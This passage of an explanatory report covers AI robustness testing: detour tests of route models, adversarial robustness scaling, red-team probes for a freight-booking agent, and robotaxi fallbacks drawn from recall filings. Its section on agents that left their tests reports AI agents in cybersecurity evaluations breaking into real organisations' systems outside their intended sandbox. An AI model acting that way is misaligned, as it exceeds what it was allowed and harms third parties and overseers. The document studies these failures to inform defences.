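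Without detours, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid, meaning they followed real streets to the destination. The researchers then replaced the model's choice at a certain share of turns with another legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The table shows the percentage of valid routes.

| Training routes | Replacement turn | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
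|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, altered distances | Random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Random walks | Least likely | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The first model's training routes averaged about 38 turns, so a 1% detour rate would replace at least one turn in roughly 32% of routes (1 − 0.99³⁸). The share of valid routes fell by 30 points, so a single unexpected turn was apparently enough to ruin most of the routes that contained one.

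Training on random walks gave far better protection, presumably because the walks included streets that no efficient route uses. Model size doesn't explain the difference. The model trained on altered distances had 1.5 billion parameters, the same as the random-walk model, but did no better than the shortest-route model, which had 89 million.

Ordinary tests missed the problem because they checked one turn at a time, and nearly all the models' turns were legal. The researchers use a simple game to show that a high rate of legal turns can prove little. Two players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that chooses a column at random without looking at the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

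They instead took two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. A perfect model would score 1. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. A street map reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained impossible streets, some of which would have to pass over others. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate as the model's errors, was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's implied map was incoherent and that this made the model fragile.

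### Whether the map was wrong

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute this explanation for the random-walk model. They found an accurate map in its internal activity. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the model's current position from that activity at least 90% of the time. They also altered the activity to represent a different intersection, one next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then chose the correct turn from the new position in more than half of cases, so it was using the map.

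Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to the model losing track of its position. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for a wrong one can become stronger and make an illegal turn more likely. This happens mainly on long journeys when the destination is still far away. Such states made up only 0.1% of those in ordinary routes, but repeated detours push the model into them. When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal, the success rate under frequent detours rose from 63% to 72%. The improvement supports their explanation, though most of the failures remained.

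The original diagnosis may still be right for the other models. In the shortest-route model, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with the same accuracy. Among models trained on random walks, a smaller one handled detours better than the large one (77.5% success versus 63.1%) because it lost track of its location less often.

The detour test reveals the failure under either explanation, but the fixes differ. If the model has a wrong map, it needs training that covers the missing streets. If it loses its place, it needs practice on long, indirect journeys or an outside system that tracks its position.

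### Predicting orbits without the law behind them

Changing the question can expose a gap, just as changing the route can. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated planetary orbits until it could accurately predict planets' paths, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then used a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet to train the model to predict that force elsewhere.

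Newton's law gives both the force and the orbit, so a model that had learned the law should need few examples to predict forces. This model predicted them poorly. When the researchers fitted a formula to its predictions, the formula did not resemble Newton's law and changed from one set of solar systems to another. The model seemed to have learned separate rules of thumb that worked for orbits but did not extend to forces.

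One general test trains copies of a model on many small, artificial datasets that all obey the same rules, then examines how the copies extrapolate. For yes-or-no outputs, it measures how often two inputs in the same underlying state get the same prediction, and how often inputs in different states get different ones. Both measures are needed because a model that always answers "yes" scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second. Models that did better on such tests also did better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depended on the same rules.

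A developer therefore can't rely on a model's accuracy at its old purpose when reusing it for a new one. The orbit model would pass any test of how well it predicts paths and still be useless for calculating forces.

### Size, training and thinking time in language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compared how well several model families handled adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model fail, on classification tasks. It found that larger models were not consistently more robust unless they had explicit safety training.

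Adversarial training, in which a model is trained on such inputs, helped. Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to benefit from it. Attackers still had the advantage at every size studied, because the compute they needed grew more slowly than the compute used for defence. For instance, if the attacker's compute grew with the square root of the defender's, using 100 times as much compute for defence would only force the attacker to use 10 times as much. The study suggests that the balance could shift towards defence if both model size and adversarial training keep growing.

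A third possibility is to use more compute while answering. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, reason for longer without any adversarial training for the tasks. Robustness improved across a variety of attacks, and in many cases their success rate approached zero. There were important exceptions where more reasoning didn't help.

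Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in smaller open models. But when an attacker could access the intermediate reasoning, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A setting that improves robustness in a product that hides the reasoning can therefore reduce it in a product that exposes the reasoning.

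*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers one explanation for the mixed results, which is that extra computation helps more when the parts of an adversarial input resemble the training data. It reports that models that were already more robust gained the most, and that model size did not account for the results. The Go programs loosely fit this pattern. After nine rounds of adversarial training, search protected the program from the fresh adversary much better than it had protected the original KataGo. A developer might therefore get more from a little adversarial training followed by longer reasoning than from longer reasoning alone.

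These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are better evidence of what each kind of spending does than of how robust current models are.

### How much a failure found by search matters

High average skill, even after very long RL, does not limit how badly a model can do in the worst case. But a failure found by search may almost never occur in use. Professionals and enthusiasts used the Go program KataGo for years after its release in 2019 with no known case of anyone exploiting its weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones.

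The risk depends on who or what could steer the system into the failure. Let q be the failure rate in ordinary use, a the share of uses in which someone tries to cause the failure, and w their success rate. The overall failure rate is

(1 − a)q + aw

Suppose the ordinary failure rate (q) is one in a million, one in a thousand users (a) tries to cause the failure, and those users succeed 90% of the time (w). The overall failure rate is then about 0.09%, or 900 times the ordinary rate. If nobody has a reason or the means to cause the failure, a is zero and the rate stays at one in a million.

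The values of a and w can change quickly. After Wang and colleagues published their results, others used the ring to beat several Go programs, including some whose networks were not public. A system's own planner can also lead it to its weak points, as can circumstances such as roadworks that force repeated detours.

### Choosing the probes

The developer of an agent that books freight and negotiates prices with carriers can test how well it recovers when forced off its usual path. At 1%, 10% or 50% of steps, the developer replaces the agent's choice with a permitted one that it ranked low, while keeping the job possible. If a booking takes 20 steps, about 18% of runs at the 1% rate will contain an override. If the success rate falls by around 18 points, almost any departure from the usual path ruins the booking. If it falls by only 2 points, the agent usually recovers.

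Swapping a convention tests whether the agent follows a notice that contradicts its habits, as swapping two function names did for language models. For example, the developer might state clearly that one carrier lists weights in pounds instead of kilograms, then compare the agent's bookings with the ones it makes for the same shipments listed in kilograms.

The third probe changes the opponent, because tests with cooperative carriers reveal little about how the agent would handle a carrier who wants to overcharge. The developer can train another model to push a fixed copy of the agent into the worst possible deal, inside a sandbox where no booking is real. For each mistake this search finds, the developer can follow Tseng and colleagues' criteria for robustness and record whether a person would have avoided it, how much compute the search needed to find it, and whether giving the agent more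 time to reason removes it.

After each repair, the developer should train a new opponent against the repaired agent, because retesting with the old one covers only the attack already known. If finding a new attack costs ten times as much as finding the first, that may deter a carrier that stands to gain a few hundred dollars from one shipment, but not one bidding for the company's entire freight contract.

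## Choosing a fallback, with evidence from robotaxis and deployed agents

Developers can't find and repair every weakness before release, so a deployed system also needs a fallback for situations that it or its monitor judges it can't handle. It can continue cautiously, stop, ask a person, hand over control, or work within a restricted set of actions, but each option is safe only under certain conditions.

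| Fallback | What makes it safe |
|---|---|
| Continue cautiously | Extra care, such as a lower speed, reduces the danger at hand |
| Stop | The system can stop where it does little harm, stay stopped as long as necessary and start again afterwards |
| Ask a person | Someone with enough information and authority answers in time |
| Hand over | A competent person is ready to take control and knows how |
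| Restrict permitted actions | The operator can identify the dangerous actions, places or times in advance and enforce the limit |

Robotaxis provide the best-documented evidence on these choices. Thousands drive on public streets, and US companies must explain each safety recall in a public filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

### Crash rates and what they leave out

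The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. Streetsblog reports that the institute found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes for Waymo, while Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports roughly 65% fewer crashes. Waymo itself reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries. By contrast, Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin.

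An average of this kind can coexist with poor performance in unusual conditions. Suppose robotaxis crash 73% less often than people on 99% of their miles and five times as often on the other 1%. If people crash equally often on both kinds of mile, the robotaxis' overall rate is

0.99 × 0.27 + 0.01 × 5 ≈ 0.32

of the human rate, which is still 68% lower. Crash statistics also leave out harm without a collision, such as blocking an ambulance, as Streetsblog points out.

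### Driving on when the car should have stopped

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt.

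Slowing down helps when the danger depends mainly on speed, as it does near pedestrians, but much less when the danger comes from entering an area at all. The detector worked in this case, so a test of detection alone would have missed the problem. Waymo responded the same day by restricting where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and changes to their maps. Its recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and NHTSA listed the restrictions as an interim remedy while Waymo developed a final one.

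A car can also stop correctly and then start again too early. Drivers in the United States generally have to wait for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had a separate rule against getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the update, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

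The rule against blocking other vehicles already existed, but it had not caused this behaviour before the prediction software was updated. The update broke a fallback that nobody had meant to change, so developers need to retest fallbacks after every update to any part of the system.

A similar conflict arose around freeway construction. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to identify closures. But on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains that the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

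Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and resumed it on 25 June, after starting to install new software. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The remedy combines several fallbacks: the cars slow down if they may be in a construction zone, remote staff can give them more help, and operational changes make them less likely to enter planned zones. This combination makes sense on a freeway, where stopping in a moving lane can itself cause a crash.

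### Smoke and emergency scenes

On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox encountered heavy smoke in Las Vegas that hid an active fire scene with no traffic cones around it. Quartz (2026) reported that the car braked sharply while trying to steer clear, then stopped. A remote worker guided it backwards, and firefighters and other responders then put out cones to close two of the three lanes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

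Stopping and asking for help therefore limited the harm, but only after the car had reached the scene. Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke and could get in the way of emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). Zoox had found no other event of this kind, but without knowing how often its cars had encountered heavy smoke, an outsider can't tell whether they rarely fail in it.

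In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" Companies often use that term for such situations, meaning that they are too unusual to have featured in ordinary planning. NHTSA had documented driverless cars entering active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and flashing lights.

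The letter gives no rate and, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), identifies no companies or specific incidents. It is therefore stronger evidence that the problem recurs than of how often it does. But a city has fires and road accidents every day, so a fleet will regularly meet emergency scenes even if each car rarely does.

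### Why a larger fleet needs a lower failure rate

The expected number of gaps that a fleet meets each day is

N × m × r

where N is the number of cars, m the miles each car drives per day and r the number of gaps per mile. Waymo's fleet has grown fivefold to nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. Suppose 800 cars each drove 100 miles a day and met one gap per 100,000 miles. The fleet would meet 0.8 gaps a day. With 4,000 cars and half as many gaps per mile, it would meet 2 a day, or 2.5 times as many. Just to keep the total constant, the rate per mile would have to fall by 80%.

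Zoox may face a more severe version of this problem. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA has given Zoox permission to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. Using all of it would add 5,000 cars to a fleet that had 105 at the time of the recall. The rate of gaps per mile would then have to fall by about 98% to keep the daily total from rising.

Emergency services deal with the total number of blocked streets, so a regulator needs to track incidents per city as well as per mile, even though each car might still be safer than before and safer than a human driver. Expansion can also raise the number of incidents per mile, because new cities have different weather and road layouts.

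### When many cars stop for the same reason

Stopping is safest when one car does it in a place where others can pass. In the San Francisco power cut, many cars stopped at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in any hour, independently of the others. On average one car stops per hour, and the chance that ten or more stop in the same hour is about one in ten million. If a single cause instead stops all 1,000 cars together once every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks, the average is still one per hour.

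Cars in the same fleet share software, maps and a communications service, so their failures are likely to have common causes. Engadget reported that a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road in Wuhan. The seven construction-zone failures in one day also look more like the result of a shared weakness than of seven unrelated faults.

San Francisco had another large jam on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to watch fireworks. Entrepreneur, citing the New York Times, reports that Waymo cars blocked intersections and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens of stranded cars, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports around a dozen.

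Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home* reports that, according to Waymo, unplanned road closures contributed to the congestion. A crowd that size would probably have caused long delays anyway, so the cars can't be blamed for all three hours of delay. But some cars ran out of battery power and needed a tow truck. A stopped car can therefore become harder to clear the longer it waits, and a safe stop requires enough charge to drive away afterwards.

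On the same night, other Waymo cars failed by continuing to drive. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* that at least two drove through lit fireworks and that one of them, which was empty, caught fire. Making every car more willing to stop might have prevented this but worsened the jam. The better response depends on the kind of gap and on what the rest of the fleet is doing.

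### What asking and handing over require

A remote helper service can work well when cars have isolated problems but fail when one problem affects many cars at once. Suppose ten helpers each take two minutes per request, so together they can answer 300 requests an hour. A car with an isolated problem gets help immediately, but if 1,000 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits 200 minutes. With twice as many helpers, it would still wait 100 minutes.

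Outsiders can't do this calculation for real fleets. US Senator Markey (2026) asked seven companies about their remote assistance, and they refused to disclose how often staff intervene. He found that staff generally give guidance or approval instead of steering the car, and that companies have different standards for staff qualifications and connection delays. He also acknowledged that remote assistance may be an important safeguard, as it was in the Zoox incident.

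Helpers also need clear limits on what they can authorise. Streetsblog says regulators should know which actions a helper can approve, how the company records them, and how quickly it can withdraw that authority. Without these limits, a hurried helper could approve a dangerous move that the car would not have made on its own.

Handing control to a person can shift the problem to someone with more urgent work. First responders have had to move Waymo cars by hand during emergencies, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026). This may be the quickest way to clear a street, but it takes a firefighter or police officer away from the emergency. An operator should count this diversion as a drawback of the fallback, even if the car moves within a minute.

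California has turned several of these requirements into law. Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, sets licensing and location rules for remote drivers and requires local technicians who can attend incidents. Companies must also notify local governments of systemwide failures, and cities can penalise them for blocking emergency operations. Most of these provisions take effect only in July 2028, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

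Federal performance standards are further off. NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it was starting work on them, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The federal regulatory agenda, published by the White House budget office (OMB), scheduled a first request for public comment for October, but The Legal 500 still described that request as forthcoming in early November. The transport department's September strategy creates no binding obligations, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*.

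A United Nations regulation for driverless vehicles, adopted in June 2026 with US support, may have more influence on what companies document. The draft that NHTSA described required monitoring after deployment and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe. Until a US standard exists, buyers and cities have to ask companies for evidence about each fallback.

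### Agents that left their tests

Stopping is often easier for a software agent than for a car, because a paused agent doesn't block traffic. But an agent that doesn't stop can reach systems well outside those its operator meant it to work on. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). That same month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part in the attack.

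In both cases the agents remained competent in a setting the testers had not intended. This made their failures more harmful, as it can in goal misgeneralization, because a weaker agent would probably have failed to get in.

For such agents, restricting permitted actions is the most important fallback, and the restriction has to work even if the model doesn't recognise that anything is wrong. The surrounding system has to prevent access to real targets, because an instruction to stay inside the test isn't enough. Testers have to check that barrier before they start. They also need a way to halt all copies of the model at once, since the copies can go wrong together, as cars in one fleet can.

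### A worked decision

A robotaxi has reached a situation it can't fully handle. Let p be the chance that continuing cautiously causes a serious loss, L the cost of that loss and S the cost of stopping, including delays to other people. If the car asks for help, it waits T minutes at a cost of w per minute. The helper tells it to stop in a share q of cases and wrongly approves a share m of the dangerous ones. The expected costs are

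Continue = pL

Stop = S

Ask = wT + qS + pmL

The table uses invented figures, with L = $100,000, w = $4 and m = 20%. The helper tells the car to stop in 1% of cases at a dark traffic signal and in 10% of cases at a flooded lane. Continuing at a dark signal means treating it as a four-way stop.

| Situation | p | T | S | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dark signal | 0.01% | 30 seconds | $100 | $10 | $5 | $100 |
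| City-wide power cut | 0.01% | 30 minutes | $1,000 | $10 | $132 | $1,000 |
| Flooded lane | 10% | 30 seconds | $100 | $10,000 | $2,012 | $100 |

The best fallback is asking for help at a single dark traffic signal, continuing in a city-wide power cut, and stopping at a flooded lane. The junction may look identical in the first two cases, so the operator has to tell each car how long the queue for help is and how many other cars have stopped. With the figures for the single signal, asking is worthwhile only if the expected wait is under 1 minute 45 seconds.

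The result also depends heavily on p, which is hard to estimate in an unfamiliar situation. Suppose the car estimates a 0.01% risk at each single dark signal, but in one case out of 20 it has missed something and the true risk is 10%. The average risk is then about 0.5%, and the expected cost of continuing rises from $10 to about $510. Stopping, at $100, becomes slightly cheaper than asking, at about $105. A developer should repeat the calculation with the error rate from tests on held-out kinds of gap, as well as with the car's own confidence.

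A restriction can be worthwhile if the car may choose badly. Suppose half of the cars that meet a flooded lane would drive in, as the one in San Antonio did, and half would stop. Each encounter would cost an average of $5,050. If closing flood-prone roads to the fleet on a stormy day costs $3,000 in lost trips, closing them saves money when the company expects more than about 0.6 encounters that day.
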